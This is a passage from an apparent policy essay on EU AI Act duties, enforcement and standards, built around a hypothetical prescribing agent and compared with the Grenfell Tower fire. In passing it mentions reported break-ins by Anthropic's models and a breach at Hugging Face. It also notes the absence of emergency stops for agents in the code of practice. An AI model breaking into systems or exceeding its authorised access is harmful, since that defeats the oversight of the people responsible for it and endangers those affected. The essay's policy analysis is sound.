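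A hospital that bought an AI office assistant to summarise letters and then had it draft prescriptions would become a provider in this last way. That seems fair, since the hospital chose the new use and the seller may know nothing about it. But the hospital would have to show how the assistant works and how reliable it is, and most of that information could come only from the seller.

The seller stops being the provider of that system but must still help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies what this help includes. The seller must give the hospital enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and the ways the system fails, and give it targeted access for testing. If a seller refuses once these rules apply, authorities will be able to fine it up to €15 million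 or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or, for small companies, whichever is lower).

The seller has no duty to help under Article 25 if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. There is a case for this exception, because a company that did not want hospitals as customers should not have to open its product to one that ignored the restriction. But the exception is generous to sellers, since one sentence in the terms of use might be enough to leave the hospital with all the duties of a provider and no right under Article 25 to the information it needs.

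Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May are stricter on a related question. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, a seller cannot keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category with a bare disclaimer if its other materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. Authorities could read Article 25 in a similarly strict way, but it is uncertain whether they will. The wording adds to the uncertainty because the exception, read literally, sets aside the whole paragraph, including the rule that the seller stops being the provider. The legislators probably meant only to lift the duty to help.

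### A prescription based on an old blood test

Suppose a small company sells hospitals an AI agent that drafts prescriptions for patients about to go home. The agent runs on a large developer's model. It checks patients' kidney function through a connector, another firm's service that fetches laboratory test results and puts them into a standard format. The connector used to return "pending" when a result was not ready. Since an update, it has returned the patient's previous result instead, with the date in a new field that the agent does not read.

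One patient's kidneys have failed since they were last tested eight months ago. The agent mistakes the old result for a new one and drafts a normal dose of a heart drug that builds up in the body when the kidneys are weak. A doctor with sixty drafts to sign that afternoon signs this one, and the drug poisons the patient.

Software that helps doctors choose a treatment is normally a medical device that an outside body must assess, so the agent is high-risk. The Act's duties for such products begin in August 2028 but are treated here as already in force.

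| | Its duty under the Act | What it needs to know | Where it would have to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (provider of the model) | To document the model and inform companies that build on it | How those companies use the model, and with which tools | The small company |
| Small company (provider of the system) | To manage the risks of the whole agent, design it for oversight and monitor it in use | That the model seldom questions the age of a figure, that the connector has changed, and how carefully doctors read the drafts | The developer, the connector firm and the hospital |
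| Hospital (deployer) | To follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, watch for problems and report them | What the agent does when a result is missing, and what the doctor should check | The small company |
| Connector firm (none of the three roles) | To agree in writing with the small company on information and assistance | That an agent uses its results to draft prescriptions | The small company |

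The small company has the widest duty because it must manage the risks of the whole agent, including the parts it did not make. It could have prevented the poisoning by having the agent reject any result the agent could not date. But it would have seen the need for this only if it had known about the model's habit, which the developer had noticed in testing, and about the update, which only the connector firm knew of.

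Even a conscientious developer could have given only a general warning about dates, since it did not know about the connector. Gardhouse and colleagues stress that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when a model works in a particular place with particular tools. In one experiment they describe, Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. After a month of losses, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same improved system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

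The doctor was the last check. The small company must either build means of oversight into the agent or specify measures for the hospital to take, such as having a pharmacist check the date of every kidney test. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the hospital's duty is much weaker. It has to follow the instructions, but that general duty does not clearly extend to setting up elaborate oversight. A hospital short of pharmacists could argue that one competent doctor was enough.

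The hospital must tell the small company about the poisoning, and the company must then work out what went wrong. It needs the developer's help with the model and the connector firm's record of the update to do so. Gardhouse and colleagues note that companies must report a serious incident once they can establish a causal link to the AI, and that this link is hard to establish when several parts produced the harm together. The small company would report the injury under the EU's rules on medical devices, which apply instead of the AI Act's own reporting rule for injuries of this kind.

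### The firms that supply the tools

*Regulating AI Agents* calls this the "many-hands problem" and finds that responsibility, control and knowledge are split among different companies. The small company is responsible for the agent, but the developer controls the model and the connector firm controls the data. Each knows things about its own part that the small company cannot see. The Act assumes that companies further down the chain can manage the risks using information from companies further up, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this information will be detailed or prompt enough.

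They consider tool suppliers perhaps the hardest part of the problem. Much of what an agent can do, and much of the danger it poses, depends on its tools. Yet their makers are often neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act leaves their duties mostly to contracts. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. The AI Office may draft template contract terms, but companies need not use them.

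How much a contract helps the small company depends on its bargaining position, which is usually weak. The 2026 amendments add fines for breaking the rule on written agreements. However, the fines are for "providers and operators", and the Act defines an operator as a provider, a deployer, an importer or one of a few other parties, none of which clearly includes a firm that supplies ordinary software. An authority could therefore probably fine the small company, but probably not the connector firm, if the two had no written agreement. If the connector were free, open-source software, the Act would not require an agreement.

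There are good reasons not to regulate every tool. An agent may use a calendar, a map and a currency converter in one task, and volunteers who maintain free software would be unlikely to accept legal duties to hospitals they have never heard of. A narrower rule would have been enough here, such as one requiring firms that sell a service to makers of high-risk systems to warn them before changing what the service returns.

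### The case for divided duties

If the law held only the hospital responsible for the agent, the hospital would answer for a model it could not properly test and a connector whose update it could not see. If the law held only the developer responsible, the developer would answer for a connector it did not choose and might well forbid medical uses altogether. Reed and colleagues argue that a law that put every duty on one party would make that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has both knowledge and control.

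Some work is also better done once than many times. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, which the developer can do more reliably than the companies that build on the model.

A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 shows the principle working fairly well. It covers AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and it holds each company responsible for what that company can decide. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system that is intended to make such images, or one that can foreseeably make them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system in order to make them, so a deployer whose image generator produces one by accident has not broken the ban.

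The prescribing agent is a harder test for the Act because the harm came from how its parts worked together. The Act addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to see to the safety of the whole. That is close to a lead responsibility, so Gardhouse and colleagues go slightly too far, at least for high-risk systems, when they write that no participant has responsibility for the resulting risks. The weakness is that this duty falls on whichever company puts its name on the system, which in the example is a small firm with little power to make its suppliers share information. The connector firm, which controlled the change and knew about it, has the lightest duty of the four, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that duties should follow knowledge and control.

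### Who enforces which duty

National market surveillance authorities, which already check whether products on sale are safe, enforce the rules on most high-risk systems. The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. An agent usually combines a system and a model, so the national authorities and the AI Office may both oversee it.

The original Act gave the AI Office some powers over AI systems whose provider had also made the underlying model. The 2026 amendments made the Office solely responsible for these systems and extended that responsibility to systems whose model comes from another company in the same group, and to AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the change to 2 August 2026. For all these systems, the Office can inspect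 a company's premises, question its staff, order it to explain how a system works, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to investigate, and may wait up to four months for a decision on whether it will.

Under the amendments, the AI Office would supervise a hiring assistant that a large developer built on its own model and sold, but a national authority would supervise the same assistant if a start-up built it on that model. The amendments therefore left enforcement divided where different companies make the model and the system built on it, and united it only where one company makes both, which is where the problem of many hands is mildest.

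National authorities supervise some systems regardless of who made them, including systems for running critical infrastructure, for the courts and related to regulated products. The prescribing agent is a medical device, so a national authority would supervise it even if the developer had built it. After the poisoning, that authority could investigate the small company and the hospital, while the AI Office would have to judge whether the developer had documented its model properly. The national authority could ask the Office for information about the model that it could not get otherwise. The Act gives neither body clear power over the connector firm.

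The patient has less power than any of them. The Act gives citizens no private right of action, so she cannot sue a company for breaking it. She can complain to an authority and sue under other laws, but any compensation would depend on those laws. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the public also gets only limited information about high-risk systems and general-purpose models, so enforcement of the Act depends almost entirely on the authorities.

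### Thirty-six people

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the AI Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff. The whole Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that they work in six units, including one for robotics and one called "AI for Societal Good". By comparison, METR has about 30 staff and focuses almost entirely on the risks of agents.

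Low pay makes it harder for the AI Office to recruit. Gardhouse and colleagues put the basic salary for a senior technical post there at $52,000 to $109,000. The UK AI Security Institute, also a government body, pays $126,000 to $175,000, and METR pays $200,000 to $340,000. It is also unclear where the Office would get the computing power to test the largest models, or whether it could safely test them on machines rented from commercial cloud providers.

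The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for models wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech website, reported in September that eight think tanks had asked for 160 people by 2030. The amended Act requires that the Office receive adequate resources, but it guarantees no particular sum because the funding is subject to the EU's normal budget procedure.

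Many national governments are behind too. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would serve as their single point of contact. Only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai. Germany's draft law proposed 100 posts for its national body.

The authorities have so few people that they will probably rely more on complaints than on inspections. The AI Office has opened channels for the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models. The small company in the example could use the last channel if the developer's documentation was inadequate, but it may well hesitate to report a supplier it cannot do without.

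### Pooling what the authorities know

Gardhouse and colleagues propose, as a useful starting point, that the AI Office or another central body bring together the information the Act already requires companies to provide. They would also give companies further down the chain the technical means to monitor and override an agent's actions. They think regulators should keep monitoring how agents behave in use, because most reports under the Act describe a product before anyone has bought it. They add that contract law, liability law and financial regulation already govern much of what agents do and could fill some of the gaps.

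Pooling reports would help most when the same fault appears in several places. If three companies' agents used the same faulty connector, authorities in three countries might each receive one puzzling report, and a central body could notice what the reports had in common. Irregular missed a pattern like this across its customers' tests.

The proposed pool could miss the poisoning if it held only information collected under the AI Act. National authorities must already pass reports of serious incidents under the Act to the Commission, but the poisoning would be reported under the rules on medical devices. The connector firm reports to no authority, so nobody could have found its update in the pool before the patient was harmed. Somebody would also have to read the reports, so the staffing problem would remain. Giving the small company the means to halt its own agent as soon as the data change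 would do more for this patient, although the company would first need a way to detect the change.

### What applies now

If the prescribing agent poisoned a patient this month, only the developer among the four would have substantial duties under the AI Act, though medical device law would already bind the small company. Duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, chatbot providers have had to ensure that people are told they are talking to a machine, and organisations that publish deepfakes have had to label them.

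The duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 25, start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The EU postponed them mainly because the technical standards were not ready. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt until their makers change the design significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where existing product law protects people equally well, and it may limit some of the Act's duties for those products, including those in Article 25.

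Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information". Under the amended rules on AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply.

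In October the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the EU AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and the break-ins by Anthropic's models. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, calls the requests an investigation, but a request for information commits the Office to much less than an investigation would. None of these accounts mentions a fine.

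Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

Virkkunen said the requests covered security, monitoring how models are used, and external evaluation. The request about external evaluation is relevant to Irregular. Irregular did not make the models and does not obviously count as a deployer, so the AI Office may have to rely on Anthropic to find out what Irregular did.

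## The European bodies that write the detailed rules for AI

Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the company that sells the prescribing agent will have to make it achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". The Act does not define that level and relies on technical standards for the detail. CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, write those standards. Both are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries.

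### From a law to a technical instruction

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set "essential requirements", which describe the result a product must achieve, and left the technical means to harmonised standards. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that lists the legal requirements to cover. A committee of experts drafts the standard, outsiders can comment, and the national members normally vote on it. The Commission then checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

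After that, the authorities must presume that a product that meets the standard complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this "presumption of conformity" moves the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the product breaks the law. A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance in another way, but that is often expensive.

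For AI, the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. More than 1,000 experts contribute to it, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026).

### How accurate is accurate enough?

A standard can specify how a company should measure something without specifying what result is good enough. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an app that supposedly detects melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8 per cent accuracy. If two people in every thousand have a melanoma, a program that always answers "no cancer" is also right 99.8 per cent of the time.

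Suppose two better programs each examine the same 10,000 people, 20 of whom have a melanoma.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 19 | 16 |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 2,994 | 499 |
| Share of all answers that are right | 70 per cent | 95 per cent |

Program B is more accurate in the statistical sense, but it misses four cancers while program A misses one. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC that "accuracy" in the Act means how well a system does the task it was designed for. That definition rules out relying on the bottom row alone, but it does not settle whether finding three more cancers is worth about 2,500 more false alarms.

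The draft standard on accuracy will probably not set a threshold either. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to choose, measure and validate metrics and what to document, but to leave the threshold to the provider. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, but the same researchers found it uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

A reasonable argument for leaving the threshold out is that how many missed cancers to tolerate is a question about values, which a committee of engineers has no special authority to answer. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for EU law to bar standards from defining ethical values or fundamental rights. But if neither the legislators nor the committee sets the threshold, the company that sells the program does. The company could then follow the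 standard's procedure, set a lenient threshold and still be presumed to comply. An authority could challenge the threshold, but it would have to prove its case without a number in the law or the standard to cite.

### Three years of missed deadlines

The Commission sent its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. In June 2025 the Commission issued a revised request that matched the final law and set a new deadline of August, which they also missed.

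The two bodies had to answer to the Commission, which requires a progress report every six months. But the Commission also contributed to the delay. It had asked the experts to start on standards for a law that legislators were still rewriting, and its revised request came only two months before the revised deadline. It also knew that the work was in trouble, because about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, scope and the way they fitted together.

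The Commission also decided against using an existing international standard for managing AI, because it judged that the standard defined "risk" differently and had different aims from the Act. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new one, which took more time. The decision was probably right, since a standard that didn't serve the law's purpose would have given companies an undeserved presumption of compliance.

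In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If the public consultation on a draft went well, the members would skip the final vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. The plan also means that a company could get the benefit of a standard whose known faults the committee had put off correcting.

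If standards are missing or inadequate, the Act allows the European Commission to write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was "concerned by the delay" and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act, but was not planning common specifications at that stage. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

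By then the Commission had proposed, in the autumn of 2025, to delay the law itself. One aim was to give companies the standards, specifications and guidelines before the duties began (Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and critics said Europe had caved in to large technology companies (Insurance Journal's *EU Countries, Lawmakers Clinch Provisional Deal on Watered-Down AI Rules*, 2026). The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*).

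The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the final approval to 29 June. The duties for high-risk systems in sensitive areas such as education moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The preamble to the amending law gives "the delayed preparation of standards" as a reason, alongside slow preparations by national governments, but does not name anyone responsible for the delay in the standards.

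Legislators had a decent argument for waiting. Without standards, a small company would have had to work out what the Act required, and it might have guessed wrong. But the postponement also removed most of the pressure on those who were late. CEN and CENELEC got more time, and the Commission avoided having to write the rules itself. Patients, job applicants and others whom the high-risk duties are meant to protect lost a year or more of protection and had no direct say in the schedule.

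The first standard appeared in October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and checks its work and monitors its products after sale. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July. The other standards were still in development on 21 October.

### A code that lets developers choose

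Developers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standards to follow, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. They have a voluntary code of practice instead. Independent experts chaired the drafting, which took nine months and involved more than a thousand participants from industry, universities and civil society. The Commission published the code in July 2025 and has endorsed it, but following it does not give developers a presumption of conformity.

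When Gardhouse and colleagues wrote about the code, twenty-four developers had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused and continues to oppose it publicly.

The code requires signatories to choose and justify safety measures, but lets them judge which measures are "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art". It mentions ways of identifying AI agents, rules for how agents communicate and tools for monitoring incidents, but requires none of them. Developers of the most powerful models must assess loss of control, among other risks. Yet Gardhouse and colleagues find no discussion in the code of emergency stops or other specific means of controlling an agent, which looks like a serious omission after the break-ins of 2026.

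This freedom is easier to defend than the missing threshold in the accuracy standard, because a signatory has to explain its choices to the AI Office. It must send the office a framework for handling the most serious risks, and a report on each covered model by the time the model goes on the market. Most providers of high-risk systems, by contrast, will assess their own products and keep the documentation in case an authority asks for it. The code's weak point is that the AI Office's small evaluation unit has to judge whether two dozen developers' explanations are adequate.

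Critics also objected to how the code was drafted. The Act gives model developers the leading role in drafting codes and everyone else a supporting role. Near the end of the drafting, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati argued in an article for Tech Policy Press that several large American developers had privileged access and too much influence on the text. Gardhouse and colleagues repeat the concern, but Oueslati is one of those colleagues, so this is not independent confirmation. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that not every American company got what it wanted, though others may have. The drafters would have struggled without the developers, who know most about their own models. The objection is stronger if some developers saw drafts or met the drafters when other participants could not.

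### Whom the standard-writers answer to

Until 2016, lawyers tended to regard harmonised standards as private self-regulation that courts should not review. That year, the EU's Court of Justice decided *James Elliott Construction*, a case about defective stone that an Irish supplier had sold to a builder. Johansen's *When the technical meets the political* recounts that the Court held harmonised standards to be "part of the law of the Union" because they have legal effects, which meant the Court could interpret them. The Court also stressed that the Commission closely supervises the drafting and checks the result.

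The Commission accepts both of those tasks. It told the Ombudsman that it must ensure the standards meet the law's requirements, but that CEN and CENELEC are responsible for their technical content. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21's work as observers without a vote. The division of labour is sensible, but a standard could satisfy a vaguely worded law and still be poor engineering. The Commission could then say that it was not responsible for the content, and CEN and CENELEC could say that the Commission had approved it.

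A second case concerned public access to the standards, which the national bodies sell. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four standards. The Commission refused, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned it, because people have a right to see the law that applies to them. According to Euronews (2024), CEN and CENELEC responded that the standards remain under copyright.

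These rulings helped prompt a complaint about the AI standards. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the Commission for the minutes of a JTC 21 working group and the names of its experts' employers. The Commission said it had neither. CEN and CENELEC's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and their code of conduct generally forbids participants to reveal who else attended. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July.

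Accounts of who employs the committee's experts differ. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the members as drawn largely from industry. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. But independent consultants may have industrial clients, and the complainants had asked for consultants to disclose theirs. Outsiders cannot check either account without the experts' names and employers.

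The Commission argues that the 2024 ruling covers only standards it has listed in the Official Journal, and so not drafts or minutes. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not convinced that the matter was closed. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026 to the Commission's president, she noted that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants.

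Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission kept the standards bodies accountable and would review their work properly, but suggested ways it could encourage them to be more open. She could examine CEN and CENELEC only through the Commission, but the inquiry still obtained documents from them and made a detailed account of the process public, which no court case had done for the AI standards.

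The 2016 ruling let judges interpret a standard, and the 2024 ruling let the public read one. Neither decided whether the experts, CEN and CENELEC, or the Commission would owe compensation to a person harmed because a standard required too little.

### The breast implants and their certifier

Courts have gone further with certifiers, the private firms that check whether some products meet the rules. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved the company's quality system. By the time the French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants. PIP became insolvent, so many of the women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

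One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany for €40,000. The certifier had inspected PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. Schmitt argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the industrial silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The Court left the question of whether a patient could claim damages to national law.

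Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. But in 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Women with the same implants, approved by the same certifier, therefore had different chances of winning depending on where they sued, and those who won in Paris had waited more than ten years.

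TÜV Rheinland could truthfully say that PIP had deceived it. Thompson's treatment of ignorance suggests the reply that certifiers exist partly because manufacturers sometimes cheat, and that announcing every visit makes cheating easy. EU legislators seem to have agreed, since the medical device rules they adopted in 2017 require certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

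The prescribing agent would need a certifier of this kind. That certifier might escape blame for the poisoning, since the connector's update could have come between two visits and left no evidence in the company's files. The providers of most other high-risk AI systems may certify themselves, so a rejected job applicant or student would have no independent certifier to sue.

### Why leave the rules to experts?

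The usual defence of this arrangement is that legislators don't know enough to write technical rules, which is plainly true of AI. A parliament would probably get it wrong if it tried to specify how to test a cancer detector, and the Commission reasonably says that turning legal requirements into specifications takes people with technical and industrial experience. The method has worked tolerably well for machinery and lifts. The EU also funds groups outside industry. Its annual grants average €1.37 million for a consumer group and €366,000 for the trade unions' confederation, and cover all their work on standards.

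The record on AI so far gives little support to defenders' further argument that experts can revise a standard faster than legislators can amend a law. The Act took about 39 months to go from proposal to publication, and the first standard came about 41 months after the Commission's request. Legislators then amended the Act in less than a year. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a first standard is harder to write than a revision, and the most urgent amendments only changed dates. But slow revision is also a problem beyond AI. According to the Product Compliance Institute's *Results of the evaluation of the EU standardization strategy* (2025), many of the harmonised standards in the Official Journal are more than five years old, which means they predate ChatGPT.

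The argument from expertise is the better of the two, but it justifies giving the experts only the technical questions. JTC 21 is well placed to specify how to count a cancer detector's missed melanomas and false alarms. A public health authority could set the highest acceptable rate of missed melanomas, publish its reasons and change the rate as the programs improve. Patients would then know who had chosen the rate, even if it was a bad choice.

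## The Grenfell Tower fire and the accountable person for a building

English law on tall buildings once divided duties much as the rules on AI do now, making each firm responsible for its own part without putting anyone in charge of the whole. On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a council-owned block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. The government set up a public inquiry, which heard evidence on more than 300 days and disclosed over 320,000 documents, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report published* (2024). Before the inquiry finished, Parliament passed a law that makes a designated party accountable for the safety of each occupied tower. The inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, explains how the gaps in responsibility arose in far more detail than any account of an AI incident so far.

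### How the panels got onto the tower

The fire began in a fourth-floor kitchen and spread to the cladding, an outer layer added in a refurbishment completed in 2016. Each panel had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two thin aluminium sheets. Once the cladding was alight, the flames reached the top of the 24-storey tower in less than half an hour.

Arconic made the panels. Its own tests from 2004 onwards showed that they burned much worse when folded into box-like cassettes, the form used at Grenfell, than when riveted flat. Arconic kept those results from the British Board of Agrément, a private certifier, which in 2008 issued a certificate covering both forms. Celotex, which made most of the insulation behind the panels, used fire-resistant boards to help its product pass a large fire test in 2014 and did not mention them in its marketing. The inquiry found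 that both companies had deliberately misled the market.

In a test the government commissioned in 2001, panels of the same type burned violently, but the housing ministry did not publish the result or tighten its guidance. In 2013 the coroner who had investigated six deaths in a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower, urged the ministry to review that guidance. The ministry had not finished the review when Grenfell burned.

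The firms that refurbished the tower had not seen the hidden tests, but the inquiry found that competent professionals would have known enough to reject the panels without them.

| | Role | What it failed to do | Whom it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant management organisation | Ran the tower for the council and commissioned the work | See that the fire engineer finished its strategy | The professionals it had hired |
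| Studio E | Architect | Recognise that the panels were dangerous | The fire engineer, the cladding firm and building control |
| Exova | Fire engineer | Analyse the new outer wall, which it had left for a later draft | The design team, to come back with details |
| Rydon | Main contractor | Get a fire engineer's advice on the cladding | Its architect and its cladding firm |
| Harley Facades | Cladding contractor | Ask basic questions about the materials | The rest of the team and, in the end, building control |
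| The council's building control department | Checked the work against the building regulations | Examine the wall properly before certifying the work | The experience of the firms involved |

The inquiry concluded that everyone who had a say in choosing the materials thought somebody else was responsible for ensuring they were safe. This is what Sagan calls social shirking. The evidence is much better than in the Irregular case, because the people involved had to explain under questioning what they had left to others.

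### Blame at the inquiry

The firms kept blaming one another for years. In his closing statement, the inquiry's lead counsel, Richard Millett, described a "merry-go-round of buck-passing". The BBC's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry* reports that he said many of the organisations knew the risks well and all of them ought to have known. The Independent quotes Anne Studd, who represented the mayor of London, as telling the inquiry that each organisation preferred "to move the blame up or down the line".

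The firms had good legal reasons to admit nothing, since they faced civil claims and a police investigation. Witnesses from the refurbishment gave evidence only after the Attorney General undertook not to use their own oral answers to prosecute them. But the inquiry named firms and individuals in its findings, unlike the 11 September commission, which had avoided blame. It found that Studio E bore a very significant degree of responsibility and that Rydon, Exova and building control each bore considerable responsibility. Those findings don't divide a fixed total of responsibility among the parties, which fits Zimmerman's view that extra wrongdoers can multiply responsibility.

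Responsibility for regulation was also divided. The housing ministry was responsible for building regulations, the Home Office for fire services and the business ministry for construction products. Councils and private inspectors competed to approve building work, while commercial bodies tested and certified materials. The inquiry called this fragmentation "a recipe for inefficiency and an obstacle to effective regulation", and recommended a single construction regulator answering to one minister.

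### The four questions at Grenfell

Nearly every party involved could have prevented the disaster. Any of the firms choosing materials could have insisted on a different panel, building control could have refused to approve the wall, Arconic could have disclosed its test results, and the ministry could have banned such panels, as it did in 2018.

The parties that knew most about the panels, Arconic and the ministry, had seen them burn but were not working on Grenfell. The architect and contractors who were working on it had not tried to find out whether the panels were dangerous. The developer in the medicine case resembled Arconic in that it knew its product's weakness but not the patients, though it had at least warned its customers of the weakness in writing.

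Before the fire, builders had to comply with the building regulations, and a fire safety order of 2005 made whoever controlled a block's common parts responsible for fire precautions there. But it was unclear whether the common parts included the outside walls until Parliament settled the point in 2021, so that person's duty may not have covered the wall that burned.

After the fire, the parties had to answer to several forums, each with limited powers. The inquiry could compel evidence but by law could not decide anyone's civil or criminal liability. In 2023 around 900 survivors, residents and bereaved relatives settled a civil claim against a group of companies and public bodies, reportedly for about £150 million, without a court deciding who was to blame.

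The criminal process has been much slower. On 30 September 2026 the police announced that they had sent prosecutors files on 20 companies and organisations and 54 individuals (Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people*). The organisations include the housing ministry and the borough council (Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026)). The possible offences range from corporate manslaughter to fraud and misconduct in public office (The Star's *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026)). Prosecutors have promised decisions before the tenth anniversary, in June 2027, and any trials would follow. Bovens warned that holding each individual to account for their own contribution would be slow, and more than nine years after the fire, prosecutors have still not decided whether to charge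 anyone named in the files.

### What the law now requires

The Building Safety Act 2022 followed a review in which the engineer Judith Hackitt found widespread confusion about who was responsible for what. The Act's strictest rules cover "higher-risk" buildings, which are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high and contain at least two homes. Hospitals and care homes of that height also count during building work.

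Once people live in such a building, it must have an accountable person, usually a company or a council, that owns the common parts or has a legal duty to repair them. If there are several, the one responsible for the structure and exterior is the principal accountable person, and a tribunal can settle disputes over who that is. At Grenfell, the principal accountable person would very probably have been the council, which owned the tower, even though another organisation ran it.

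Accountable persons must assess the risks of fire spreading and of the structure failing, and take all reasonable steps to control them. The principal accountable person must also register the building, explain in a safety case report how those risks are managed, and run a system for residents' complaints. Accountable persons can hire a managing agent to do the work but remain answerable for it. Someone who neglects these duties without a reasonable excuse, and so puts people at significant risk of death or serious injury, can go to prison for up to two years.

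Other parties answer while building work is under way. If a council wanted to reclad a tower like Grenfell today, it would go through roughly these steps:

1. As the client, the council appoints a principal designer and a principal contractor and checks that they are competent. The designer must plan and coordinate the design so that the finished work will comply with the regulations, and the contractor must do the same for the construction.
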